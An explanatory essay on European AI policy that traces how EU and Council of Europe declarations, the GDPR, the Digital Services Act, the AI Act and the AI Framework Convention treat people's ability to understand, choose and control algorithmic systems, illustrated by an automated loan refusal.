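# Understanding, choice and control over influential technologies in European AI policy

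## What does the principle ask for?

A recurring principle in European policy on artificial intelligence (AI) is that people should be able to understand, choose and control the technologies that influence their behaviour or their access to goods and services. The European Union's *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* (2022) (the Digital Rights Declaration) contains a version of it, committing the EU and its member states to informed choice, openness about algorithms and personal control over data. Parts of it are also in binding laws on data protection, online platforms, consumer contracts and AI itself. The principle applies to simple formulas, such as one a bank uses to calculate a credit score, as well as to newer AI products such as chatbots.

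### Three abilities, two kinds of technology

Under this principle, a person understands a technology if she knows that a system is at work and why it gave the result it did in her case, even if she doesn't know how engineers built it. She has a choice if she can use the system, refuse it or take an alternative. She has control if she can correct the information it uses, contest its result or stop it.

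These technologies affect people in two ways. Some shape behaviour. The software behind a social media feed predicts what will hold a user's attention and orders posts and advertisements to match. Its influence builds up over thousands of small selections, hardly any of which would be worth a complaint. Other technologies determine access. A credit score, for example, affects an applicant through a single decision to grant or refuse a loan.

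The person's own position differs too. Someone who scrolls through a feed is its user and can, at least in theory, close the app. When a bank scores someone, the bank uses the scoring software and the person never touches it. EU law calls the bank the "deployer", and the person is the affected person, the one about whom the system helps to decide. The European Parliament's *EU institutions endorse declaration on digital rights and principles* lists "freedom to choose whether to use and interact with AI systems" among the declaration's themes. That describes the position of a feed's user quite well, but it offers much less to an affected person, because someone else chose to use the system.

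There is no sharp line between shaping behaviour and determining access. If a platform shows advertisements for cheap loans only to people its software predicts are wealthy, it influences who applies and therefore who gets cheap credit.

### A loan advertisement and a refusal

Suppose a woman in an EU country sees an advertisement for a personal loan on a social media app. The platform has profiled her, meaning that its software has used her personal data to predict something about her, in this case that she may want to borrow. She applies on the bank's website. The bank's software calculates a score from her answers and credit history, and rejects her application within a minute because the score is below the bank's cut-off. Nobody at the bank looks at it. This is an automated decision because no human had a meaningful part in it and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on her.

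She might not understand why she saw the advertisement or why the bank refused her. She may think everybody sees the advertisement, when the platform picked her out because she had been reading about overdrafts. The bank may tell her only that she did not meet its lending criteria, and not that software made the decision.

People can have less choice than they appear to. The app may have a setting that turns personalisation off, but she would have to know about it and find it, and leaving the app could mean losing contact with friends. She can apply for the loan at another bank, but if the other banks buy their scores from the same credit agency, she will get the same score at each.

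Control often fails because of practical details. She can tell the app to hide loan advertisements and then see them return under another advertiser's name. Her credit file may list the debt of a stranger with a similar name, and she may have no quick way to get it removed. If she writes to the bank to complain, an employee may reply by repeating her score.

She can have any one of these abilities without the others. The bank might send her a full explanation, listing every factor and how much it counted. But if no other lender will consider her and the bank hears no appeals, she understands her position and can do nothing about it. If she can choose among ten competing lenders but none reveals how it scores people, she has no basis for choosing between them. She might also have a right to contest the refusal but not know which record to dispute, in which case she can only ask the bank to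 look again.

That last case suggests that choice and control depend more on understanding than understanding depends on them. A good explanation has some value by itself, since it can tell the applicant what to change before she next applies. But control does not depend completely on her understanding, because a conscientious employee who reopens the file could find the stranger's debt without her help. European law relies a good deal on this kind of control by proxy, usually called human oversight. It means assigning people who can follow, correct, override or stop an AI system, and in the loan case those people work for the bank.

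### Which Europe, and which kind of text

Two separate organisations, the European Union and the Council of Europe, write the European texts on this subject. The EU has 27 member states and makes laws that can bind companies directly. The Council of Europe is older, set up in 1949 to promote democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Its *Member States* lists 46 countries, including all 27 EU states and others such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. People often confuse the two, partly because the EU has institutions called the European Council and the Council of the European Union. The Council of Europe has an official page about the confusion, *Do not get confused*.

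Each organisation has its own court. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg belongs to the Council of Europe and hears cases against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg ensures compliance with EU law. The loan applicant could not bring a case against her bank in Strasbourg, but after trying her national courts, she could argue there that her country had failed to protect her rights.

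The kind of text matters as much as its author. EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments*, a guide on the EU's official law website, sets out the instruments that the EU's treaties provide for:

- A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every EU country. The bank has to obey it as it stands.
- A directive binds each country to a result and leaves the form and means to national law. It normally reaches the bank through a national statute, so the details can differ between, say, Portugal and Poland.

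The same list includes decisions, which bind those they are addressed to, and recommendations and opinions, which bind nobody. It does not include declarations. A declaration is a public statement of shared aims that creates no legal duties by itself, and the Digital Rights Declaration describes itself in those terms. The applicant could quote it in a letter to the bank, but she could not win a case on it alone.

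A treaty is an agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, and it binds those that ratify it once it has entered into force. Signing is usually only the first step, and ratification can be slow. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has been open for signature since September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and Japan, but only one ratification, made by the EU on 15 May 2026. That ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The EU also declared when ratifying that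 it would apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act, so a private bank's customers in the EU would have to rely on EU law for the treaty's protections.

### The EU laws behind the loan

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. It gives people the right to see and correct data about themselves and to object to some uses of it. It also restricts automated decisions. In the loan example, it covers both the platform's profile of the woman and the bank's score.

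The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Platforms must explain the main criteria they use to order what users see. The very largest must also offer a version of the feed that does not rely on profiling, assess and reduce the risks their services create, and submit to independent audits.

EU consumer law consists of several acts, most of them directives. They forbid misleading and aggressive selling, invalidate unfair contract terms and require traders to give certain information before a customer signs. A separate directive covers consumer credit, including how lenders advertise loans and check whether borrowers can repay.

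The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is the newest of these laws and the only one written specifically for AI. Like product safety law, it mostly places duties on the companies that develop AI systems ("providers") and on deployers, and gives individuals few rights. It also leaves the GDPR almost entirely unchanged, so the bank has to comply with both.

### How the AI Act works, and when

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans some outright, such as AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It permits high-risk systems subject to extra duties. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must assign competent staff to do so. Some systems also carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.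 Most other systems face few or no specific requirements, while general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, have their own rules.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and selecting job applicants. The second is to be part of a product, such as a medical device, that already falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The bank's scoring system is high-risk under Annex III. An ordinary social media feed falls under neither annex, so most of the relevant rules for feeds come from the Digital Services Act.

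These layers take effect at different times. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the affected uses and warns organisations not to treat the amendment as a general pause. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*; the last comes from the amendment.

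| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy rules and the first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules apply, including the transparency duties; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material apply; older generative systems must mark their output as AI-made |
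| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a "sandbox", a supervised scheme for testing AI, in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to Annex III uses, credit scoring included |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Legislators agreed to the delay because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The amendment's preamble describes the changes as simplification "without reducing the level of protection". That is hard to reconcile with the position of someone who applies for a loan in December 2026. Under the original calendar, her bank would already have had to assign trained people to oversee its scoring system. The AI Act now does not require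 this for another year, so she has to rely mainly on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

The amendment also softened a duty that was already in force. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must "take measures to support" its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This could matter to an applicant whose complaint is handled by an employee who does not understand the score.

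Some banks may not have to meet the December 2027 deadline. A high-risk system that is already on the market or in use by then is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, if a single unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, the provider can keep selling others of the same type and model under the old rules, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Private lenders have no final date, so a bank that does not significantly change the design of an old scoring system could still use it to refuse applicants in the 2030s without ever taking on the high-risk duties.

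## What do European declarations say, and do they bind anyone?

Since 2018, European institutions, governments and experts have issued statements about what people should be able to do when AI affects them. The principle summarises several of these texts. Each contains parts of it, in different words and with different people in mind, but the clauses on understanding, choice and control are usually separate from the question of who gets a loan or a flat. None of the statements can by itself bind a company, largely because of who wrote them.

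### Who wrote them

Two of the main texts come from political bodies. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, where member states' governments take decisions, adopted the *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) on 13 February 2019. The presidents of the EU's Parliament, Council and Commission signed the Digital Rights Declaration on 15 December 2022, as Pingen reports in *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles Signed* (2023).

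Experts wrote the others. The oldest is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent panel that advises the Commission. It opens with a warning that its views are not an official Commission position. In November 2026, the group and the Commission's chief scientific advisers issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

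The International Forum on Digital and Democracy's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of Mind* (2026) has the least official standing of these declarations. It is a call from participants in a forum at an AI trade festival in Cannes. Fifteen people signed it in February 2026 and invited anyone who shared its aims to sign too.

### Choosing whether to rely on a machine

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies gave the broadest version of the principle. The group starts from the word "autonomy", which in philosophy means people's capacity to set their own rules and choose their own goals. In the group's view, only humans have this capacity, so "autonomous" is the wrong word for a machine, however advanced. The group still uses the word, in quotation marks, because it has become common.

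It therefore says that people must have knowledge about these systems and control over them, and must be able to choose "whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions to them". It also requires the systems to be transparent and predictable, since users could not otherwise step in or shut them down when they thought it morally necessary.

A single paragraph covers all three abilities, but the group has in mind someone who hands a task to a machine, such as a driver who switches on automatic steering. When a bank uses a machine to assess a loan application, it is the bank that delegates the task, not the applicant. On a literal reading, the freedom to choose whether to delegate would therefore belong to the bank.

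Other parts of the statement help her more. Under human dignity, the group writes that there are limits to how far algorithms may classify people, especially without their knowledge. It also argues that "meaningful human intervention and participation must be possible" in matters that concern people, and that it is wrong to decide about people as if they were objects or data, even where the technology allows it. A bank that lets software refuse applicants, tells them nothing and involves no staff would seem to go against both principles. But the group does not explain where the limits lie or what a refused applicant could demand.

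It also does not explain how much knowledge is enough. It describes some of the most powerful AI systems as opaque, and gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in ways that, according to the group, nobody can fully understand. It still requires knowledge and transparency. These positions are compatible only if a partial account of how a system works is enough. For the loan applicant, for instance, knowing which debts the software counted may matter more than knowing the formula.

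The group also mentions, without endorsing them, two new rights that were under debate at the time: a right to meaningful human contact and a right "to not be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". The second would end credit scoring, both good and bad. The Digital Rights Declaration contains no right that broad.

### What the EU institutions promised in 2022

The agreed wording of the Digital Rights Declaration is in the Council of the European Union's *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the Digital Decade* (2022), the text that the Council received for approval that November. Its chapters pair short statements about what everyone should have with lists of commitments by the three institutions. The chapter called "Freedom of choice" contains the points closest to the principle:

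- Point 8 describes AI as a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being.
- Point 9 calls for everyone to be able to benefit from algorithms and AI, including by "making their own, informed choices in the digital environment". They should also have protection against harm to their health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Point 10 calls for everyone to be able to choose freely which online services to use, with objective, transparent, easily accessible and reliable information to go on.

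Point 9 covers choices "in the digital environment". These may be choices among settings, apps or products, and do not have to include doing without AI. Points 8 to 10 contain no freedom to choose whether to use AI systems at all, although the European Parliament presented the declaration as including one. The closest wording is in the preamble, which mentions the importance of "freedom of choice in interactions with algorithms and artificial intelligence systems". That wording does not clearly cover avoiding AI, since someone can have choices within an interaction they cannot avoid.

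Point 10 has a different weakness. It would help the woman in the loan example compare lenders' websites before she applied, but the freedom to choose a service would be of little use to her once a lender had turned her down.

On understanding, the institutions commit to "an adequate level of transparency" about the use of algorithms and AI, and to making sure that people know when they are interacting with them. The first commitment could cover the applicant if "adequate" includes telling her that software refused her. The second may not, because she interacts with a web form and the scoring software runs behind it.

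Control comes up mainly in another chapter, on privacy, where it means control over data. Point 17 says that the protection of personal data includes people's control over how others use it and who receives it. The institutions commit to ensuring "effective control" of data and to letting people move it easily from one service to another. This helps someone whose credit file contains a stranger's debt, but it gives her no say over the scoring formula or the cut-off, and a lender can treat her badly even when the data is accurate.

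### What it means to pre-empt a choice

The most distinctive promise in the Digital Rights Declaration is that technologies such as AI will not "pre-empt people's choices, for example regarding health, education, employment, and their private life". The signatories did not define "pre-empt", but in ordinary English, to pre-empt a choice is to act before the person can make it.

If a school uses software to predict exam results and puts pupils with low predictions on a vocational track without asking them, it has pre-empted their choice of education. A jobs website does something similar if it never shows women a vacancy for an engineer because its software predicts that they will not apply. Nobody has refused the women anything, and they may never find out that they had a choice.

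The signatories' examples do not include loans, insurance or shopping, but the words "for example" mean these could still be covered. A platform that advertises cheap loans only to people it predicts are wealthy would be quite a good example, since everyone else loses the chance to consider those loans.

The bank's refusal is harder to describe as pre-empting a choice. The applicant had already chosen to borrow, and the bank then decided not to lend to her. If that pre-empted her choice, so would every refusal by a human loan officer, and the promise would become a right to credit. The promise more plausibly protects people's chance to decide for themselves, while other clauses, above all the one on human supervision, cover decisions that others make about them.

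### From the draft to the signed text

The European Commission published its draft *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the Digital Decade* on 26 January 2022. By November, several of the clauses about AI and choice had changed.

| Subject | Draft of the European Commission, January 2022 | Text before the Council of the European Union, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Technologies must not "pre-determine" them | Technologies must not "pre-empt" them |
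| Human supervision | Of "outcomes affecting people" | Of "all outcomes affecting people's safety and fundamental rights" |
| Openness about algorithms | "Transparency" | "An adequate level of transparency" |
| Data used by algorithms | Suitable for avoiding "unlawful discrimination" | Adequate for avoiding "discrimination" |
| Online services | People can "effectively choose" | People can "effectively and freely choose" |
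| Control over data | A commitment to easy transfer between services | The same, plus "effective control" |
| AI at work | No specific commitment | Human oversight of important decisions about workers |
| Targeted advertising | No specific commitment | Limits on exploiting people's vulnerabilities and biases |

The change of verb in the first row, from "pre-determine" to "pre-empt", probably widened the promise a little. Showing that software pre-determined a choice would mean showing that it settled what the person would choose, which even very persuasive advertising seldom does. Software can pre-empt a choice just by acting before the person chooses.

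The change to human supervision, by contrast, narrowed the commitment, even though it added the word "all". The draft would have covered a refused loan, because the refusal affects the applicant. Under the final wording, she has to connect the refusal to her safety or her fundamental rights. She could do so if the software discriminated against her or misused her data. The connection is much weaker if the software simply misjudged her ability to repay, although that mistake might harm her just as much.

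Workers did better in the negotiations than borrowers, tenants and benefit claimants. The institutions commit to ensuring that human oversight "is guaranteed in important decisions affecting workers", whether or not fundamental rights are at stake, but they make no equivalent commitment to the other groups. It is hard to see a principled reason for the difference, since losing a home can do as much damage as losing a job.

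The Commission consulted the public before writing the draft and published the results in the European Commission's *Report on the stakeholder consultation and engagement activities* (2022). One proposed principle was that algorithms should respect people's autonomy and free will, so that nobody would be "limited or purposefully misguided" by them. Of the 579 people and organisations that rated it, 77% considered it very important and another 15% important. The respondents were volunteers with an interest in the subject, so these figures are weak evidence of what Europeans in general think.

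The consultation's wording was better than any later wording in one respect, because it included "limited" as well as "misguided". "Misguided" covers influence on behaviour, and "limited" could cover access, since software can shut someone out of a service without misleading her. The Commission's draft kept the idea of protecting choices but dropped "limited", and no later text restored it.

Respondents were less supportive of a second principle, that everyone should benefit from algorithms that foster their well-being. Only 48% called it very important, and some found it unclear. The Commission left it out of the draft. The negotiators then added human well-being to point 8, where it is still unclear because a person's well-being can conflict with her own choices. For example, an app that locks her out at midnight may be good for her sleep, but it respects her informed choice only if she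 turned the lock on herself.

Several respondents also asked for a guarantee of alternatives, so that people would not depend too heavily on particular technologies from large corporations. Others wanted public services to remain available offline for people who are uncomfortable with digital ones. The final text partly addresses these requests. It describes the planned digital identity as voluntary, which the draft had not done, and the preamble adds that the declaration does not affect policies on offline access to public services. However, the declaration does not promise offline access, so a town hall could close its last counter without contradicting it.

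### Protecting thought from influence

In 2019, the Council of Europe's ministers focused on how algorithms affect people's minds. They warned that machine-learning tools can increasingly predict choices, influence emotions and thoughts, and change what a person was about to do, sometimes without the person noticing. They saw this as a growing threat to people's right "to form opinions and take decisions independently of automated systems".

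The rest of the text suggests that the ministers meant the right to decide independently of automated systems mainly as protection against manipulation. Read strictly, the right would cover far more, since hardly anyone in Europe now chooses a route, a film or a news story without some help from software. The ministers asked governments to start public debates on where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins. They described manipulation as influence that may be subliminal, exploit weaknesses or undermine the independence of a person's decisions. The EU has since banned some forms of manipulation in the AI Act.

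The ministers also observed that algorithms shape the surroundings in which "users and non-users alike" make decisions, and that sorting people into categories can reinforce social and economic segregation. Credit scores sort people this way. The ministers recommended digital literacy for individuals, more public awareness of how much data devices collect, and legal guarantees from governments against illegitimate interference. They did not ask that people be able to see, correct or contest the category they are placed in.

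A committee of experts had prepared the text, and its version of 16 November 2018 is the Council of Europe's *Draft Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2018). In seven places the ministers changed the experts' "must" to "should", which shows how careful governments are with words that might commit them. In the final text, for example, discussions of data protection law "should" consider children and marginalised groups, and voters "should" have access to comparable levels of information.

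The word "must" remains only in the statement that member states "must ensure" the rights and freedoms in the European Convention on Human Rights, online as well as offline. They could accept that word without taking on a new obligation, because the Convention already binds them.

The ministers committed themselves to less than their experts had proposed, but they described the problem in stronger terms. The experts had written that algorithmic tools "may be used" for commercial purposes, and the ministers changed this to "are widely used". The final text also mentions emotions and thoughts where the draft mentioned only behaviour, and it extends democratic oversight to the design of algorithms as well as their use.

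Seven years later, the Cannes Declaration applied the same theme to chatbots. It uses the phrase "sovereignty of the mind" to mean that freedom of thought should include protection against industrial-scale manipulation. It particularly targets AI that imitates a human companion. People confide in such systems, and the signatories fear that companies will use this intimacy to shape what people believe and buy.

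Their demands are more concrete than those of 2019. The signatories want providers to build in warnings about dependency and "straightforward exit routes", and never to make addiction a design goal. An exit route gives users a real choice, and a regulator could test whether a user can leave a companion app in a few steps. The signatories also want Europe to develop open-source AI models in the public interest, with a binding commitment not to use them for manipulative companions.

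The declarations make strong claims on limited evidence. The Council of Europe's ministers admitted in 2019 that the effects of personalised persuasion "remain underexplored". The Cannes signatories say the gravest danger is that a few companies or states could steer the thinking of hundreds of millions of people. They call this danger "not hypothetical" but cite no studies. They may still be right, as short public appeals rarely include citations and chatbots have changed a great deal since 2019. But their declaration is better evidence of what worried them than of how much influence chatbots have.

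### Whose agency?

The most recent statement, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism on 16 November 2026, is a joint one by the Commission's ethics group and its chief scientific advisers. In the abstract, they argue that traditional guard rails for AI are no longer enough. They would let lower-risk uses of AI advance faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies that make them.

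They advise enforcing existing law, including the AI Act, and not compromising it. This is awkward for the EU's legislators, who had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems only four months earlier. The abstract does not mention the postponement.

The abstract ends with a call to safeguard human agency, roughly people's capacity to act on their own decisions. It does not define the term or describe any choice that an individual should have. In 2018 the ethics group had written about a person deciding whether to delegate a task to a machine. In the abstract, control lies with institutions that test, monitor and oversee AI on people's behalf. The shift makes some sense, because no consumer can test a frontier AI model for dangerous abilities, while a public body with the right staff perhaps can. But expert evaluation of a model does not give an individual control over a decision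 about her own loan.

DG Humana, a small Texas nonprofit, raises the same ambiguity in its commentary *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), which asks whether the agency belongs to a system's operator, its overseer or the person it affects. Its hypothetical example is a clerk in a housing office who oversees software that ranks applicants for homes. She can move any name up or down the list, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, and cannot see what the software left out. The applicants have no way to speak to her.

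The example is invented, and we would need evidence to know whether real overseers do any better, but it illustrates a gap in nearly all these texts. A promise of human oversight gives power to the overseer. The affected person benefits only if they can reach the overseer and the overseer has the time and information to use that power well.

### Which text covers access to goods and services?

The Cannes Declaration comes closest to linking influence with access. Its signatories ask for safeguards against hidden manipulation, with "heightened scrutiny" where AI companions and similar systems play a part in education, employment or "access to essential services". This would cover a benefits office chatbot that gently talks people out of applying, but not software that rejects their applications, because rejecting an application is not manipulation.

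Point 7 of the Digital Rights Declaration calls for everyone to have online access to key public services. It covers whether people can get onto the website and use it, but does not address whether an algorithm then turns them down.

The table sets out the coverage of each text. For the joint statement of 2026 it covers the abstract.

| Text | Understand | Choose | Control | Influence on behaviour | Access to goods and services |
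|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, 2018 | Knowledge about systems | Whether, when and how to delegate | Stepping in or switching off | Yes, including nudging and profiling | Indirectly, through limits on classifying people |
| Council of Europe, 2019 | Digital literacy and public awareness | Independent opinions and decisions | Mostly through governments | Yes, the main subject | Indirectly, through a warning about sorting people |
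| Digital Rights Declaration, Council of the European Union text, 2022 | "Adequate" transparency | Informed choices; choice of online services | Over data; human supervision of some outcomes | Yes, including targeted advertising | Online access to public services, without a link to AI decisions |
| International Forum on Digital and Democracy, 2026 | Warnings about dependency; AI literacy | Exit routes | Mostly through duties on providers | Yes, the main subject | Only where hidden manipulation affects access |
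| Ethics Advice Mechanism, 2026 | Independent evaluation by experts | Not mentioned | Human oversight of riskier uses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

No row in the table combines all three abilities with access to goods and services. The 2018 statement includes the abilities but applies them to people who use machines. The Digital Rights Declaration has most of the elements, in separate chapters. Its preamble says the chapters should be read as a whole, which gives something close to the principle. That is a fair way to read a political text, but relying on it in court would be risky, because a court would look for a specific clause giving the loan applicant a right to an explanation or an appeal, and the declaration has no such clause.

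### Why the Digital Rights Declaration creates no rights

A more basic obstacle to using the Digital Rights Declaration in court is that, according to its preamble, it has "a declaratory nature" and therefore "does not affect the content of legal rules or their application". The declaration does not change any right the GDPR gives the applicant to correct her credit file, and it does not give her a right to a second opinion on her score if no law does.

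The wording of the individual points follows the same logic. Everyone "has the right" to education, freedom of expression and the protection of personal data, all of which EU law already recognises as rights. On AI, the wording is that everyone "should be empowered" to make informed choices and "should be able to" choose online services. The signatories evidently used "has the right" only for rights that already existed.

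The commitments in the *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the Digital Decade* (2023) do not bind companies either. The "we" in "we commit to" refers to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and the preamble describes putting the declaration into practice as a shared political commitment of the EU and its member states. For businesses, the declaration should serve as "a reference point". It appears in the C series of the Official Journal of the European Union, which carries information and notices, rather than the L series, which carries legislation.

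Official summaries can make a declaration sound stronger than its text. On the Council's website, the European Union says the objective is to "define citizens' rights in the digital space". Someone who read only that summary might well think that citizens had gained new rights.

According to the European Commission's report on its consultation about the declaration, digital rights groups in particular preferred legal obligations to principles, and warned that principles should not replace or undermine the law. Other participants wanted the Commission to make clear that the declaration would create no new rights, and the Commission did so.

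One defence of such a declaration is that it tells people about the rights they have. The Commission's report includes a survey of 26,530 people across the EU in autumn 2021, in which 39% did not know that rights such as privacy and freedom of expression apply online as well as offline, and 76% said it would be useful to know more about their rights. A page or two of plain principles is easier to read than the GDPR. The European Commission's *digital principles* page makes a similar case, calling the declaration "a bridge to Union digital laws and policies". After reading the declaration, though, the loan applicant would still have to find the right law.

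Declarations can also contribute to later legislation. In 2018 the ethics group asked the Commission to examine whether existing law could deal with AI or whether Europe needed new instruments, and the EU adopted the AI Act six years later. The group may have had some influence, but the order of events doesn't show how much, since many others were asking for legislation at the time.

### Who checks whether the promises hold?

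The Digital Rights Declaration makes the European Commission responsible for reporting regularly to the Parliament and the Council on progress. The Commission does this once a year, alongside its *State of the Digital Decade* report on the EU's digital targets for 2030.

The Commission judges how well the declaration's signatories are doing, even though it is one of them. It can embarrass a government that does badly, but the declaration provides no penalty and no way for an individual to complain.

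Choice and control are also difficult to measure. The 2030 targets cover digital skills, infrastructure, and the use of digital technology by businesses and public services. It is fairly easy to count the households with fast internet or the public services available online, but much harder to count the people whose choices an algorithm has pre-empted, since many of them won't know. The targets are also in some tension with protecting choice. A country that moves all its benefit applications online gets closer to the targets, but some of its residents may lose their only way to apply offline.

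### How the AI treaty differs

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence creates obligations under international law for states that ratify it, unlike the 2019 declaration on manipulation, which no one can enforce. Once the convention is in force, a government that has ratified it and does nothing will be in breach of the treaty.

That difference is still theoretical, since the convention does not yet have the ratifications it needs to enter into force.

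Even once it has them, the treaty would affect the loan applicant only indirectly. Its obligations apply to states and the EU, and reach a bank only through laws that those parties pass or already have. She could not go to the court in Strasbourg over a breach of the AI treaty alone. She would also have to show that her country had violated a right in the European Convention on Human Rights, such as respect for private life.

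## Why should people keep these abilities, and who should carry the burden?

The declarations largely take for granted that people should understand, choose and control influential technologies. The main reasons for this principle concern personal autonomy, democracy and markets. They support somewhat different versions of it, and all face the practical difficulty that nobody has time to supervise every system that affects them.

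### Autonomy, democracy and markets

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in which an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to make and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by other people. One of Raz's examples is a man stuck in a pit with enough food to survive. He makes choices all day, but about nothing more important than when to eat and sleep, so his life is not autonomous.

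The principle also requires the premise that technologies can take away people's options or steer them without their noticing. If they can, people need ways to notice and resist. Raz's independence condition fits a social media feed well. His condition about options fits access to services less well, because a person can be refused one loan and still have plenty of options. A score that every lender and landlord relies on is a bigger threat to those options. The example of the man in the pit also suggests that extra choices do not always help, as when a cookie banner offers a visitor forty switches but very few choices that matter.

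The democratic argument concerns elections and has little bearing on decisions about loans. Votes make a government legitimate only if citizens form their own opinions, which they can hardly do if a few companies invisibly select what each of them reads. The Council of Europe's ministers came close to this argument in 2019, when they defended people's right to form opinions independently of automated systems. The argument supports collective remedies more than individual ones. A careful reader who turns off personalisation is still governed by whoever millions of other voters elect, so audits of platforms may do more for her than better settings.

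The market argument is that competition rewards good products only if buyers can recognise them. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, use the standard example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers will not pay full price even for a good one. Buyers cannot judge some qualities even after purchase, such as the nutritional content of food, unless a label states them. A bank's scoring method is similar, since an applicant who is refused a loan still cannot tell whether her score was accurate. If borrowers cannot compare scoring methods, a bank gains little by improving its own. But if enough borrowers study information about scoring methods and leave bad lenders, the rest benefit without reading it, at least until lenders learn to tell careful customers from careless ones and offer them different terms.

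None of this fully explains why a bank owes a loan applicant its reasons for refusing her. She has already made her choice, her vote is not at stake, and the credit market may work well without her. Fairness is probably a better justification. The bank has made a decision that matters to her, and she should not have to bear the consequences of any mistake just because nobody would look at her file.

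### A hidden influence that helps

These reasons lead to different conclusions when someone secretly influences a person for her own good. Suppose a banking app tests which wording and timing make each customer save more, then uses the results without telling them. A year later, one customer has €2,000 she would otherwise have spent, and she is glad of it.

On Raz's account, something is still wrong, because her independence depends on how others treat her, not on how much she benefits. The market argument supports a weaker objection. She got a good product, but as long as the method stays secret, she cannot tell this app from one that uses the same techniques to sell overdrafts. The democratic argument supports no objection, although it might if the app used those techniques to get her to vote.

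Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation always reduces autonomy. *Design for Human Autonomy*, a white paper from Delft University of Technology (Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025), describes both positions. Some researchers hold that manipulated people act for ends they have not chosen, or for reasons that are not really theirs. Others hold that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous. If the second group is right, the savings app may still be doing wrong, but the wrong would have to be something like dishonesty. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation would probably not apply to the app in any case, since its user ends up better off.

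Disclosure would satisfy nearly everyone here. The app could explain what it does and let her turn it off. If she left it on, she would have both the savings and her independence. But every other app would then have to ask her too.

### Nobody has the time

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take Americans to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every website they visited. The policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, or about ten minutes' reading. They estimated from web traffic data that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all those policies would take each person 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, when people spent only about 72 minutes a day online. Skimming each policy for one basic fact would still take 154 hours a year, since participants in their online study of 212 people needed about six minutes to find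 one.

"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" puts the national cost of reading them at $781 billion a year, when the whole American online advertising market was worth about $21 billion. The dollar figure is less reliable than the hours, because almost four-fifths of it comes from reading at work, where the paper values time at twice the average wage. The number of sites is also extrapolated from weekly and monthly data, and the conclusion gives about 201 hours although the paper's inputs multiply out to 244. Still, even a quarter of that time is far more than anyone will spend reading privacy policies.

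The American legal scholar Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, criticises "privacy self-management", in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of sharing it. There are too many organisations to deal with one by one. Many harms also come from combining data that different organisations collected over time, and no one can weigh those in advance. A woman might reasonably let a supermarket record her purchases and a phone company store her location. Even with unlimited time to read their privacy policies, she could not foresee that a third company would combine the two and predict that she is short of money.

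In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) applies the criticism to the GDPR. He considers its demand for active consent better than the common American practice of treating silence as agreement. But companies need a separate agreement for each purpose, so people get many requests and click whatever dismisses them. He argues that consent loses value as the law relies on it more. Privacy policies have also grown longer. He cites an analysis of the 20 most-used apps in 2018, whose policies averaged 3,964 words, or about 16 minutes each at McDonald and Cranor's reading speed.

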